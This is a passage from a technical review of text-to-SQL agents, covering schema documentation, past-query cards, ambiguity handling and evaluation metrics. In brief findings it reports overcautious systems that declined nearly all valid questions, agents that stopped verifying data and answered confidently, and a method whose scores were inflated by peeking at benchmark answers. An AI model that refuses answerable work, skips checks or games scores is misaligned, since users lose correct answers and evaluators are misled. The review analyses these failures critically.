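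The layer helped agents reach the data. On one benchmark, the models that gave up most often did so half as often with the layer. Agents also failed less often to read files and repeated themselves less. The layer did not fix the most common remaining error, which was choosing the wrong part of the data after looking at it. This error is close to the wrong-column problem, but it also includes choosing the wrong rows and files.

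The three strongest models gained nothing on average because some of them stopped checking. Opus 5.5 stopped using tools in 73 runs where it had used them before, and started using them in only 11 where it had not. In runs where the strong models stopped checking, accuracy fell from 68% to 31%. Of 100 answers that went from right to wrong, the descriptions had misled the agent in only 2, and the agent had stopped checking in 25.

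Sourati and colleagues illustrate this with a sales table. The layer correctly describes the table as listing a price for each product, so the agent reads that column and answers. Without the layer, it would have opened the table and found a second column with discounted prices. An incomplete description can therefore cause a wrong-column error even when it is accurate. A safer entry would mention both price columns and explain when to use each, as the revenue entry for `orders` does by naming the date column.

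### Learning from past queries

Past queries record which columns people used, and most companies have thousands of them. Just letting an agent search them may help very little. Anthropic gave its agent access to the SQL behind its dashboards, tables and analysts' notebooks, and confirmed that it read this SQL before every answer, but accuracy changed by less than a point. For about 80% of the questions the agent got wrong, the files contained the information it needed, but it had not matched the question to the right past query.

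A company can instead condense the queries into a reference card for each table. *Beyond the Harness* does this at a large online retailer. A program selects past queries by how often they run and how many people rely on them, and a language model turns them into a card with common joins, filters and pieces of SQL. An automated search varies the selection and the instructions for writing the cards, and keeps the changes that improve results.

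With these cards in place of handwritten documentation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 81% of the needed tables on average, up from 71%. On 102 queries that the researchers could run, the share of correct answers rose from 25.5% to 33.3%, a difference of eight queries. The test on BEAVER was less encouraging:

| Information added to the prompt | Correct answers out of 300 |
|---|---|
| Schema and a few examples | 19 |
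| Past queries | 19 |
| Reference cards | 20 |
| Both | 27 |

The eight extra correct answers with both could be due to chance (p = 0.12). BEAVER has no record of how often people ran each query, which was an important part of the selection at the retailer. The cards helped most with choosing tables, so they may not be the best fix for a team whose main problem is confusion between two similar columns in the same table.

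In *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL*, Akgül, Kapahi and Muppidi (2026) used past queries instead of documentation. Their system at Amazon processed about 500,000 queries over 240 tables. It recorded which tables people joined and on which columns, and a language model wrote a description of each table from the queries that used it. The system also listed the business concepts behind each table, so that a question about "approved time-off requests" could lead to a table called `f_pto_agg`. Two data engineers compared its SQL with that of an ordinary embedding search on 35 questions, without knowing which was which. They preferred the new system's SQL on 70% of the questions and the embedding search's on 10%.

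On BEAVER, 95.7% of the system's queries ran, compared with 60.8% for the search. These percentages include any query that runs, even one that uses the wrong date column. BEAVER also came without query logs, so Akgül and colleagues built the descriptions from its schema files and gave the same ones to both systems. The result therefore shows that their way of finding tables leads to fewer invalid queries, but not that learning from past queries leads to better columns.

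### Notes that an agent writes for itself

An agent can also keep its own notes, as OpenAI's data agent does by saving users' corrections in its memory. Xu and colleagues describe a case where the agent had to filter for one experiment by matching exact text defined in the company's code, which it could not have guessed. In another example, the agent spent more than 22 minutes on a question about daily users of ChatGPT's image generator without its memory, and 1 minute 22 seconds with it.

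Patel and colleagues tested notes more systematically. They gave GPT-5.6 Sol, working in the Codex coding agent, 12 sample queries and access to all the databases in DAB. It wrote several sets of notes, each with a different aim. The same agent then answered the remaining questions with one set added to the prompt:

| Aim of the notes | Size | Time to write | Cost | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
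| Improve accuracy | 2.5 KB | 2.7 minutes | $1.09 | +19 points |
| Record the schema | 162 KB | 57 minutes | $9.60 | slightly lower |

The short notes are about a page long. One benefit of the long notes was that the agent spent far fewer steps exploring the schema. Patel and colleagues suggest that the agent relied on them too much for some questions, and that notes drawn from 12 examples may not suit the rest. Such over-reliance would resemble the behaviour of the strong agents that stopped checking. The useful parts may also have been hard to find in 162 KB of text, as relevant columns are in a long schema.

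A gain of 19 points is large, but on a benchmark with a few dozen questions it is about ten more correct answers at most. The score also covers the whole answer, so some of the gain could come from better text searches or output formats, which matter a lot on DAB. Still, the notes cost about a dollar, so a company can easily repeat the experiment on its own questions.

Anthropic reports a much larger gain from a bigger collection of written guidance. Claude answered no more than 21% of the data team's test questions correctly without the guidance and consistently more than 95% with it. The guidance directs the agent first to the semantic layer and then to about 30 reference files per subject. Each file explains what one row of a table represents, when not to use the table, which filters every query needs and which mistakes an experienced analyst would warn about. Anthropic sells Claude, so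 it has a commercial interest in the result. It also fixes the files when the agent fails its tests, so the 95% partly reflects fitting the files to those questions.

### Upkeep, and the harm from stale descriptions

Descriptions and business definitions have to stay accurate as the database changes. Accuracy on Anthropic's own tests fell from about 95% to about 65% in a month because the documentation files no longer matched the tables. The team now keeps the files alongside the code that builds the tables, and an automatic check flags any change to a reporting table that doesn't update its documentation. About 90% of changes to the data models now include a documentation update. This upkeep takes work, and a company that can't keep up with it should probably document fewer tables.

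Khoeurn and colleagues measured the effect of outdated descriptions. They copied 30 databases and replaced every table and column name with a code, such as `c_06e4c`, but left the business terms in the semantic layer unchanged. They updated the descriptions in one copy, while in another, 213 of the 2,312 descriptions still mentioned the old names.

| Model and tool | Original names | Codes, current descriptions | Codes, outdated descriptions |
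|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, lookup | 88.4% | 87.4% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, translator | 80.0% | 79.0% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, lookup | 64.2% | 60.7% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, translator | 59.5% | 47.4% | 35.8% |

In the first row, meaningless column names lowered Gemini's score by only one point when it could look up which code stood for which business term and the descriptions were current. Companies with bad column names can therefore get much the same benefit from a lookup as from renaming the columns.

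Outdated descriptions lowered scores far more than meaningless names did, at least for Gemini, even though fewer than one in ten descriptions was out of date. The smaller model's score fell the most, dropping 23 points even with the lookup. About half of Gemini's loss with the translator came from queries that used the old names.

In this experiment the old columns no longer existed, so a query that used one would have caused an error. Real databases often keep old columns. Suppose Finance switched from order date to invoice date last year, but the description of revenue still refers to `order_dt`. A query based on that description would run, return 550 and appear to follow official policy, which makes a false description as dangerous as a false column name.

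Language models can help write descriptions, but a person who knows the business has to check them. Anthropic had a model define metrics from raw tables and past queries. The definitions looked plausible but contained the same ambiguities the team wanted to remove, and the agent did worse with them than with a smaller set that people had written. Adding text can also lower accuracy, as it did in each of three successive rounds of additions to Anthropic's reference files.

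Changing the model can also make the guidance less effective, even if every definition is still correct. MotherDuck tuned its DABStep texts to one cheap model, which tended to skip optional texts, so MotherDuck had to put the most important rules in the part of the prompt that the model always received. A different model might need a different arrangement. MotherDuck warns that Finance and Marketing may get different answers to the same question if they use different models with the same texts.

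## What happens when a question is unusual or has several readings?

A definition of revenue helps only if the manager's question leads to it. People who don't know the database use their own words, and some ask for things it doesn't contain. Four invented questions about the `orders` table show the main problems:

| Problem | Question | What the answer depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids the columns' names | "How much did we bill in March, before tax?" | matching "bill" to `inv_dt` and "before tax" to `amt_net` |
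| Uses an in-house term | "What did the Bluebird accounts order in March?" | knowing which customers are "Bluebird accounts" |
| Fits two columns equally well | "What were March's orders worth?" | whether to add up `amt_net` (550) or `amt_grs` (660) |
| Asks for missing data | "What was our profit in March?" | costs, which the table doesn't hold |

A model that understands English well can answer the billing question, and company documents may explain what "Bluebird" means. But only the manager knows whether "worth" includes tax, and no query on this table can calculate profit.

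A model can misread a question in more ways when the database is large. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026), a benchmark of business databases, includes an imitation bank schema with 177 tables. Among them are CUSTOMER, PARTY, CLIENT and COUNTERPARTY, included to imitate what successive computer systems leave behind. For a question about "customers", the model could therefore start from any of these four tables before it considers any columns.

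### Why models return a near substitute

One test question in *TrustSQL* (Lee, Chay and colleagues, 2024) asks for the average attendance capacity of an orchestra's shows. The database records attendance but not capacity. GPT-3.5 averaged the `attendance` column and returned 1326.4, and two checks by GPT-4o did not block the answer. A manager could easily mistake that figure for the average capacity of the halls.

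Models tend to return a query even when a question is ambiguous or unanswerable, partly because researchers define the task as finding the most probable query. Some query is always the most probable, even if another is almost as likely or none fits. Lee and colleagues point out that the Spider and BIRD benchmarks also assume every question has a query, so developers gain nothing by teaching a model to decline.

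Asking a model for several readings of a question helps less than one might expect. *Probing Ambiguity* (Yin, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that models usually respond with small variations on the query they are most likely to write.

### Early tests of wording

Early researchers suspected that models did well on Spider partly because its questions repeat the column names. Deng, Awadallah and colleagues (2020), in *Structure-Grounded Pretraining for Text-to-SQL*, found that 39% of Spider's development questions named every column that the query compared with a value. They created Spider-Realistic by rewriting 508 questions to avoid such names. For example, the stadium "with the highest capacity" became the one "that can accommodate the most people". They kept the names of columns that the query returns.

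RAT-SQL, a leading system at the time, answered 72.3% of the Spider questions correctly and 62.1% of the rewritten ones. Part of that gap comes from selection, since the 508 questions were harder than average even before they were rewritten. When asked for tournaments with more than ten matches, the model chose the wrong column and returned players' first names, apparently because it didn't connect "tournaments" with `tourney_name`.

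Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021) used Spider-Syn to make a fairer comparison in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*. Four graduate students replaced words that matched the schema with common synonyms, such as "nation" for "country", and kept the reference queries unchanged. The best model's score fell from 69.7% to 48.2%. To count as correct, the query itself had to match the reference, which is stricter than requiring the same result. The score for the part of the query that lists what to return fell from 0.91 to 0.70 out of 1, while the score for filters fell only from 0.77 to 0.72.

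They also listed synonyms for each table and column and gave the model whichever one appeared in the question. This raised accuracy to 62.6% without retraining. It was an ideal case, because the list contained the synonyms used in the test, but an automatically generated list still reached 56.0%. A company could add such synonyms to its column descriptions.

Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Dr.Spider*, varied the wording more systematically. Their benchmark has 17 kinds of change, three to the database, nine to the question and five to details of the query. They first paid people to reword 100 questions in five ways each, and only 270 of the 500 versions kept the original meaning. A language model then wrote more examples of each kind, which experts checked. PICARD, the most robust system they tested, had these results for five of the changes to the question:

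| Change | Original wording | New wording | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym for the column | "whose hometown is not…" | "who were not born in…" | 71.0% | 57.2% |
| Column implied by the phrasing | "the name of teachers" | "which teachers" | 86.9% | 64.9% |
| Column implied by a description | "worked the greatest number of year" | "worked the longest" | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Column implied by a value | "own cats as pets" | "own cats" | 82.9% | 69.4% |
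| Other rewording | "singer who have a song having 'Hey' in its name" | "singers have 'Hey' in their song's name" | 79.6% | 78.3% |

Ordinary rewording hardly changed scores, but three of the four ways of avoiding a column's name lowered them by 13 points or more. In one example, PICARD returned `winner_age` instead of `winner_name` when asked "who" the youngest winners were.

Accuracy fell even further when the database stored the same fact in another form, such as a year of birth instead of an age. PICARD's accuracy dropped from 88.7% to 43.7% on these questions. A user who asks for customers over 60 cannot know that the model must first calculate their ages.

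### Do newer models still depend on the wording?

Newer systems lose less accuracy than older ones when a question avoids the column's name, but synonyms still cause errors. MAC-SQL with GPT-4 scored 86.8% on Spider, 81.0% on Spider-Realistic, which removes explicit column names from questions, and 75.2% on Spider-Syn, which replaces schema words with synonyms. *LEAF-SQL* (2026) with GPT-4o scored 82.7% on Spider-Realistic and 76.9% on Spider-Syn.

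*SQL-of-Thought* (Chaturvedi, Chadha and Bindschaedler, 2025) reports higher scores with Claude 3 Opus: 91.6% on Spider, 90.2% on Spider-Realistic and 82.0% on Spider-Syn. These scores may be inflated because, as the paper describes the method, the system compares its result with the benchmark's correct answer and tries again if they differ. A system in real use couldn't do this because it wouldn't have the correct answer. The 9.6-point gap between Spider and Spider-Syn is more informative than any of the three scores, since the advantage would apply to all of them.

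Two studies from Oracle used language models to reword questions on a larger scale. One of them, *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL* (Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth, 2025), gave a model the schema and the reference query and had it write ten new questions for each of 1,000 Spider queries. The new wording should have matched the schema at least as well as the old, but GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 77.4% to 65.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 77.1% to 66.9%.

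Some of that drop probably comes from the rewording. One original question asks for each continent's identifier, name and number of countries. The new version is "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?" A model that sensibly left out the identifier would get no credit.

*SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models handle reworded questions from four benchmarks. The researchers had GPT-5 write ten versions of each question, then ranked them by how much their grammar differed from the original. On the versions that differed most, all six models tested lost more than 10 points on Spider but almost nothing on BIRD. Spider dates from 2018 and BIRD from 2023, so the researchers suspect that the models had seen Spider's questions in training and partly remembered them. Other differences between the benchmarks could also contribute, but if memory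 is the main reason, the original Spider scores overstate how well models would do on a company's own questions, which they would not have seen in training.

Models also differ in how consistently they respond to new wording. *SQLStructEval* found that at least one rewording changed GPT-5-mini's usual query structure for 180 of 200 questions. Across the different wordings of a question, GPT-5-mini wrote an average of 13 distinct structures, while Gemini 3 Pro wrote between one and two. Two employees who ask GPT-5-mini the same thing in different words will therefore often get different SQL, though both queries may be correct.

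All these models are well behind the leading models of late 2026, which probably handle synonyms even better. But a better vocabulary won't show what "Bluebird" means or whether "worth" includes tax.

### Finding all the readings

Two benchmarks test whether a system detects that a question has several readings. AmbiQT (2023) adds near-duplicates to Spider's databases, such as a second column with a synonymous name or a table of precomputed totals, so that several queries fit the same question. AMBROSIA (2024) uses ambiguously worded questions. In "Show $150 wellness programs and day spas", for instance, the price may apply to both or only to the programs. AMBROSIA also includes vague words that could refer to more than one column.

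Yin and colleagues tested both with a method called AIR. One prompt asks a language model for the likeliest reading, and a second asks for a reading that differs from it. The system writes a query for each and runs them. If the results differ, it shows the user both readings with their results and asks which one they meant. The comparison system, IntentRL, learned from AMBROSIA's training questions and always writes five queries. Both systems could see the full database in these results:

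| System | AMBROSIA: found a correct reading | AMBROSIA: found all | AmbiQT: found a correct reading | AmbiQT: found all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, simple prompt | 79.7% | 59.0% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with AIR | 88.0% | 75.8% | 86.2% | 43.9% |
| IntentRL | 88.6% | 82.3% | 86.6% | 52.5% |

The AMBROSIA scores overstate how well systems handle ambiguity, because only 131 of its 440 test questions are ambiguous. A system could score 70% without noticing any ambiguity. AmbiQT is more relevant to the problem of wrong columns because its ambiguities come from the schema. On AmbiQT, AIR usually found one valid reading but missed another about half the time.

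Methods that find more readings also return more wrong ones. For 76% of the questions in AMBROSIA, IntentRL returned more distinct results than there were correct readings, compared with 33% for AIR. AIR returned exactly the right set for 49% of questions, and IntentRL did so for 20%.

One of AIR's misses involved a question about the "experience" needed for the best-paid job. The table has one column for the minimum number of years and another for the preferred number. AIR considered only the minimum, so it would have answered without checking which one the user meant. An applicant who met the minimum might not realise that the employer preferred more.

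### Recognising that the data isn't there

TrustSQL tests whether a system declines to answer when it should. Half of its test questions have no valid query. For many of these, the researchers invented a column that the database lacks and wrote a question about it. Some invented columns, such as attendance capacity, resemble a real one. Others would fit naturally into the schema, and some are absurd, such as the aircraft a conductor owns. The remaining questions with no valid query require outside knowledge or work that SQL can't do.

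A system scores one point for a correct answer, or for declining a question that has none. It scores zero for declining a question it could have answered, and loses *c* points for any wrong answer. If it answers correctly with probability *p*, then answering a valid question is worth the risk when:

$$p - c(1-p) > 0, \quad\text{or}\quad p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

With a penalty of 10, the system should be at least 91% sure before answering. A system that declined every question would score 50%, and only two results at this penalty beat that, at 51.4% and 50.1%. Both systems were extremely cautious. The first answered 9% of the valid questions correctly, and the second answered only one.

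Models can often tell when data is missing if they are given a separate prompt to check. GPT-4o rejected between about 89% and 99% of the invalid questions, depending on the dataset. These rates are inferred by comparing the scores on all questions with those on valid questions alone. But GPT-4o also rejected valid questions that the system would have answered correctly, and DIN-SQL's accuracy on valid questions in the Spider part fell from 75.0% to 55.8%.

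These models are old, and newer ones may reject fewer valid questions. The invented columns may also be easier to spot than real gaps. A question about "profit" in a database with revenue and some costs is harder to judge than one about a conductor's aircraft, because it requires working out which costs are missing.

### Asking a useful question

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests the whole exchange, from noticing an ambiguity to resolving it. It takes tasks with clear instructions and makes them ambiguous, for example by using a vague phrase such as "elderly people" or by deleting a definition from the company documents. Each of the 600 tasks has about four gaps that the system must fill to complete it.

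A language model plays the user. Before replying, it decides whether the system's question is about one of the planted gaps, some other reasonable detail, or something it should refuse to reveal, such as the finished query. In the conversation test, the system may ask one question for each gap plus three more. In the agent test, the system decides when to ask questions, read documents or query the database, within a fixed budget. To succeed, the system must pass the tests for the first request and then for a follow-up.

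GPT-5 completed 8.7% of the tasks in conversation and 17.0% as an agent. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best in conversation, at 16.3%. These low scores reflect both poor clarifying questions and poor SQL, and some tasks involve changing the database rather than reading it. To separate the two causes, Huo and colleagues gave GPT-5 the clarifications that two other models had obtained. Its success rate rose significantly, so GPT-5's own questions had caused some of its failures.

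The agents also spent 61% of their actions on submitting queries and asking the user questions, both of which use more resources than reading the documentation. A business user would soon tire of an agent that asked for definitions it could have looked up. The models date from 2025, and later ones may ask better questions.

### When the choice makes no difference

Some ambiguities don't affect the answer. If the company invoiced all of its February orders, and no others, in February, revenue for that month would be the same by order date or invoice date. AIR drops a reading that returns the same result as another, so the manager wouldn't have to choose between the dates.

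Two queries that return the same result today may return different results after someone corrects or adds a record. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) tested this by swapping two values in one column of AmbiQT's databases. Out of 1,206 pairs of queries, 424 gave the same result before the swap and different results after it. When the results match, the system can safely skip the clarifying question for a single figure in an email, but it should ask for a monthly dashboard because the same query will run again on new data.

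AskWise asks a question only when it has found two results that differ because of one particular choice. The researchers simulated 1,920 conversations about sales data, each with one uncertain reading and three uncertain records. A system that never asked gave the wrong answer in 580 of them, or 30%. A system that asked about everything was always right, but it asked four questions per conversation, and 79% of those questions made no difference. AskWise was also always right and asked fewer than one question per conversation on average, but it had to run 13 or 14 test queries.

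This is close to the best possible case, because the simulated user always answered truthfully and the system began with a complete list of possible readings. AIR's results on AmbiQT show how often a real system's list is incomplete.

### Is the commonest reading an error?

If most managers who ask what March's orders were "worth" mean the amount before tax, a system that answers with that amount, 550, will be right for most of them. A benchmark with one reference query would mark the answer right or wrong depending on which meaning that query uses, while AMBROSIA would mark it incomplete.

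"Revenue" is different because Finance has defined it. A model that counts it by order date is wrong at this company, even if most other companies count it that way.

If no definition establishes which reading is correct, it is reasonable for the system to guess the most likely one. This becomes a serious problem when the user can't see that the system guessed.

### Ask, or answer and state the assumption?

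Yin and colleagues argue for asking users to clarify, because a needless question takes one extra exchange, while a missed ambiguity may produce a wrong answer that nobody notices. They therefore recommend accepting more needless questions when mistakes have serious consequences.

Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the guess is to be right. If the commonest reading is right with probability *p*, a wrong answer costs *L* minutes and a question costs *q* minutes, then asking saves time when:

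$$(1-p)L > q$$

If nine in ten managers mean the amount before tax, and a wrong figure takes an hour to correct, guessing loses six minutes on average. Asking the manager takes one minute, so it saves time. If 99 in 100 mean the amount before tax, guessing loses only 36 seconds on average, so asking takes longer than it saves. Even then, a wrong figure in a board paper could do far more harm than an hour's lost work, which would justify asking.

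This calculation assumes that the user knows the answer. A sales manager may not know whether Finance uses the order date or the invoice date, in which case asking only replaces the system's guess with the manager's. Preparing questions also takes time. In its unoptimised form, AIR took about 40 seconds per question and spent more than half of that looking for alternative readings.

The model can also answer at once and state its assumption, such as "March's orders were worth 550, excluding tax." Most users can then carry on, and those who wanted the other figure can say so. This works only if they read and understand the note. A note like "based on `amt_net`" is unclear, and even a clear one like "excluding tax" may be lost when someone copies the number into a slide.

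A system can also give both figures, as AIR does in its questions ("550 excluding tax, or 660 including it"). This works for one choice between two columns, but four such choices could produce 16 totals. *AmbiSQL* (2025) instead asks a multiple-choice question about each ambiguous phrase, which is quicker to answer than an open one. Which approach users prefer is less clear, because Yin and colleagues didn't test their questions on people and Liang and colleagues simulated the replies.

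When the database lacks the data a question needs, the system can offer a related figure as long as it labels it as a substitute: "The database has no costs, so it can't show profit. March revenue was 350." The manager gets a useful figure and won't mistake it for profit. If people keep asking about profit, the data team knows to add costs next.

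## How can a wrong column be measured?

Seeing a system's assumption lets a user correct one answer, but a team choosing between systems needs to know how often each one picks the wrong column. Most measures compare the generated query's text, results or columns with those of a reference query.

Each comparison can produce a false pass, where it counts a wrong query as correct, or a false failure, where it counts a correct query as wrong.

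### Comparing the text

Exact match is the share of generated queries whose text is the same as the reference query:

$$\text{EM} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{norm}(\hat{Q}_i) = \text{norm}(Q_i^*)\right]$$

*N* is the number of questions, $\hat{Q}_i$ is the generated query for question *i*, and $Q_i^*$ is the reference query. The bracket is 1 if its two sides are equal and 0 otherwise. "Norm" removes trivial differences. In ESQ-Bench, Mishra and colleagues convert everything to lower case, standardise spaces and table aliases, and sort the selected columns. Spider's version compares the queries clause by clause.

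A query that filters by `order_dt` instead of `inv_dt` always fails an exact-match test. Most correct queries fail too, because SQL offers many ways to write the same thing. On the simplest ESQ-Bench databases, 75 of GPT-4o's 95 queries returned the right rows but only 6 matched the reference text, so exact match is almost useless for estimating accuracy.

### Comparing the results

Execution accuracy ignores the text and compares what the queries return:

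$$\text{EX} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[R(\hat{Q}_i, D) = R(Q_i^*, D)\right]$$

*R(Q, D)* is the result of running query *Q* on database *D*. This is the most widely used measure, and it normally relies on one fixed copy of the database, as in the definition in *A Demonstration of SQLyzr* (2026).

When queries are tested on only one database, a wrong query can return the right result by coincidence. Suppose the manager asks how many orders the company invoiced in March. The right query filters by `inv_dt` and counts the orders invoiced on 2, 6 and 22 March. A wrong query filters by `order_dt` and counts the orders placed on 5, 20 and 30 March. Both return 3, so the wrong query is scored as correct under execution accuracy.

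The opposite mistake, failing an acceptable query, is also common. If the manager asks what each order invoiced in March was worth before tax, the reference query returns 100, 200 and 50. A query that also returns the invoice dates is arguably more helpful, but it fails because its rows are different. *FLEX* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2024) gives two more examples, both for a question about who has the highest score. One query returns the last name before the first name. Another returns both students who share the top score, while the reference query returns only one.

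To measure how often execution accuracy is wrong, Kim and colleagues took 200 queries that two systems had written for BIRD, 100 that had passed and 100 that had failed. Three SQL experts judged each query independently and then settled their disagreements. They decided that 21 of the passing queries were wrong and 17 of the failing queries were correct.

These mistakes partly cancel out. If the same rates held for a system that scored 60%, about 13 of every 100 questions would be false passes and 7 false failures, so its true accuracy would be about 54%. But the rates vary between systems. Kim and colleagues used a language model to re-score 50 systems and found fewer false failures among those trained on benchmark examples. They suggest this training teaches a model to lay out its results as the benchmark does. Execution accuracy may therefore give these systems higher scores even if they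 choose columns no better.

### Allowing for harmless differences

In SNAILS, their study of column names, Luoma and Kumar tried to reduce both kinds of mistake. A program first compared each generated query's result with the reference result. The generated query had to return every column in the reference result but could return others, and the rows could be in any order unless the question specified one. Luoma and Kumar then read every query that passed and rejected those that didn't answer the question.

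Under this procedure, the query with the added invoice dates would pass. The count by `order_dt` would also pass the program's check, but a person reading it should notice the wrong date. Some correct queries would still fail, because nobody reviews the ones the program rejects. For example, a query that correctly returns two tied students would fail if the reference returned only one.

Relaxed rules can change a score a lot, as they did for FLINT, the financial system described earlier.

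Other measures give partial credit. *BAPPA* (2025) uses Soft-F1, which scores how much two results overlap and is less sensitive to column order and missing values. In their benchmark of Dutch official statistics, Lageweg and colleagues calculate a similar score from the numbers in the two results.

Partial credit can make a wrong column look like a minor mistake, depending on the form of the answer. If the manager asks for a list of the net amounts invoiced in March, a query that uses the order date returns 200, 50 and 300 instead of 100, 200 and 50. Two of the three numbers match, so the query scores 2/3. If the manager asks for the total, the same wrong column gives 550 instead of 350, and the query scores 0.

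### Running the queries on several databases

Coincidental matches become rarer if both queries run on several databases with different contents. A query then passes only if it matches the reference on all *m* of them:

$$\text{TS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\left[R(\hat{Q}_i, D_j) = R(Q_i^*, D_j)\right]$$

Suppose a second copy of `orders` has one more row, for an order placed on 31 March and invoiced on 3 April. The right query still returns 3, the number of orders invoiced in March, but the query that uses `order_dt` now returns 4, so it fails the test.

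Zhong and colleagues introduced this method, called test suite accuracy, in 2020. According to the survey *Recent Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022), they generate databases that can distinguish the two queries. The survey still lists false passes as a weakness, since a wrong query passes if no database contains a row that makes the two results differ.

Mishra and colleagues use a similar idea to measure what they call silent divergence. For each question, they write a plausible wrong query and plan an extra database to expose such mistakes. They count a passing query as divergent if it returns the same result as the wrong query on the main database or breaks a stated rule on the extra one. Only the extra database can separate right queries from wrong ones. Every passing query returns the same result as the reference on the main database, so comparing it with the wrong query there shows only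 whether the wrong query also matches the reference.

Not all of the extra databases are finished, so the published rates rely on a simpler rule that mainly flags passing queries whose text differs from the reference. This rule labeled 92% to 99% of GPT-4o's passing queries as divergent, depending on the size of the database. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that these rates mostly reflect the same weakness as exact match, and they had no confirmed case of a divergent query to report.

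### Searching for a database that separates two queries

Instead of generating databases and hoping that one exposes the mistake, a program can search for one that does. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SpotIt*, did this with formal verification. No method can prove in general whether two SQL queries always agree, so they settled for a limited version. Two queries are equivalent up to a bound *K* if they return the same result on every possible database with at most *K* rows in each table:

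$$Q_1 \simeq_K Q_2 \iff R(Q_1, D) = R(Q_2, D) \ \text{ for every such } D$$

For the two counts of March orders, the search would go like this:

1. The program starts with a table of one row and treats the row's two dates as unknowns.
2. It turns each query into a logical condition. The right query counts the row if `inv_dt` is in March, and the wrong one counts it if `order_dt` is.
3. It adds the condition that the two counts must differ, and passes everything to a solver, a program that looks for values that meet a set of conditions.
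4. The solver finds a row such as an order placed on 31 March and invoiced on 3 April. The right query returns 0 and the wrong one returns 1.
5. The program builds this tiny database and runs both queries on it to confirm the difference.

If no single row could distinguish the queries, the program tried two, and so on up to five. An earlier checker stored each date as a single number, which was enough to compare dates but not to extract a year or month. Klopfenstein and colleagues added proper dates and text operations, which raised the share of BIRD queries the program could handle from about 85% to 95%.

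They applied this check to the passing queries of ten systems on BIRD's 1,533 development questions. Scores fell by 9.8 to 13.5 points, and the ranking changed. When they also tested every system on the databases found for the others, CSC-SQL dropped from 71.3% to 57.8% and from first place to fourth. The search took less than four seconds on average when it found a difference.

Most of those overturned passes did not involve an error in the generated query. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of CSC-SQL's overturned passes by hand. The generated query was wrong in 26% of them, the question was ambiguous in 10%, and the reference query was faulty in most of the rest. One ambiguous question asks how many male patients with Behçet's disease had a test between 1995 and 1997. The reference query counts examinations and the generated one counts patients, but both return 2 on BIRD's data.

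The check overturned 207 of CSC-SQL's passes. If 26% of those were real errors, about 54 queries matched by coincidence, or 5% of everything that passed. Because the sample is so small, the true share could easily be from 3% to 8%.

That is far below the 21% that Kim and colleagues' experts found, partly because the two studies measured different things. The formal check only compares the generated query with the reference query, so it passes a query that repeats the reference's mistake. The experts compared each query with the question. Neither study reports how many of the false passes involved a wrong column.

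A formal search can also produce false failures, because it includes data the company would never have. For example, `SUM(amt_grs) / 1.2` gives the right March revenue, since the gross amounts always include 20% tax. The schema doesn't contain that rule, so the solver would find a row with a different tax rate and report that the queries differ. That difference matters only if the tax rate could change.

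The program also has trouble with complex SQL. On 135 questions from Spider 2.0, it could handle only 51% of GPT-5's passing queries, though it still found a difference in 8 of the 57.

### Comparing the columns

None of the measures so far checks the columns themselves. To do that, a program extracts the set of columns in the reference query, $C^*$, and in the generated query, $\hat{C}$, and measures how far they overlap:

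$$\text{recall} = \frac{|C^* \cap \hat{C}|}{|C^*|} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{|C^* \cap \hat{C}|}{|\hat{C}|} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Column recall is the share of the needed columns that the query used, and column precision is the share of the query's columns that were needed. F1 combines them into one number that is high only if both are high.

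For March revenue, the reference query uses `amt_net` and `inv_dt`. A query that filters by order date instead uses `amt_net` and `order_dt`. One of its two columns is right, so its recall, precision and F1 are all 1/2. Published figures aren't always comparable, because some studies also count tables. Luoma and Kumar count them in SNAILS, which would raise this query's recall to 2/3 because it uses the right table.

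Column recall and execution accuracy often disagree, as these five queries on the original four rows show:

| Generated query | Actually correct? | Execution accuracy | Column recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of orders invoiced in March, filtered by `order_dt` | no | pass | 0 |
| March revenue, filtered by `order_dt` | no | fail | 1/2 |
| March revenue, from `amt_grs` divided by 1.2 | yes | pass | 1/2 |
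| Net amounts invoiced in March, with invoice dates added | yes | fail | 1 |
| March revenue, filtered for April by mistake | no | fail | 1 |

Column recall catches the coincidental match in the first row, but it penalises the valid alternative in the third. It also misses the wrong month in the last row, because it only measures which columns appear. The two measures are more informative together. A query that returns the correct result but has low column recall is either a coincidental match or a valid alternative, and there should be few enough of these for someone to read them all.

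Luoma and Kumar prefer recall to precision for judging finished queries, because an extra column often does no harm. A model that counts orders may write `COUNT(order_dt)` where the reference has `COUNT(*)`, which names no column. The two return the same number as long as no order date is missing. Luoma and Kumar also used `COUNT(*)` in their reference queries where they could, so that a model would not lose recall for leaving out an arbitrary column.

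They also calculated recall for each column, which is the share of reference queries using that column for which the generated query uses it too. If 20 reference queries use `inv_dt` and the system uses it in only 8 of those cases, its recall for `inv_dt` is 40%. A data team can then see which column needs a better name or description.

The same formulas can measure a schema filter, with $\hat{C}$ as the columns that the filter keeps. Because a high average can hide many incomplete selections, Luoma and Kumar also report perfect recall, the share of questions for which the filter kept everything:

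$$\text{perfect recall} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{recall}_i = 1\right]$$

A filter could score 100% by keeping the whole schema, so a team should also record how much of it the filter keeps.

### A language model as judge

A language model can read the question and both queries and decide whether the generated one is correct. This can catch coincidental matches and accept harmless differences, but how well it works depends heavily on what the prompt contains.

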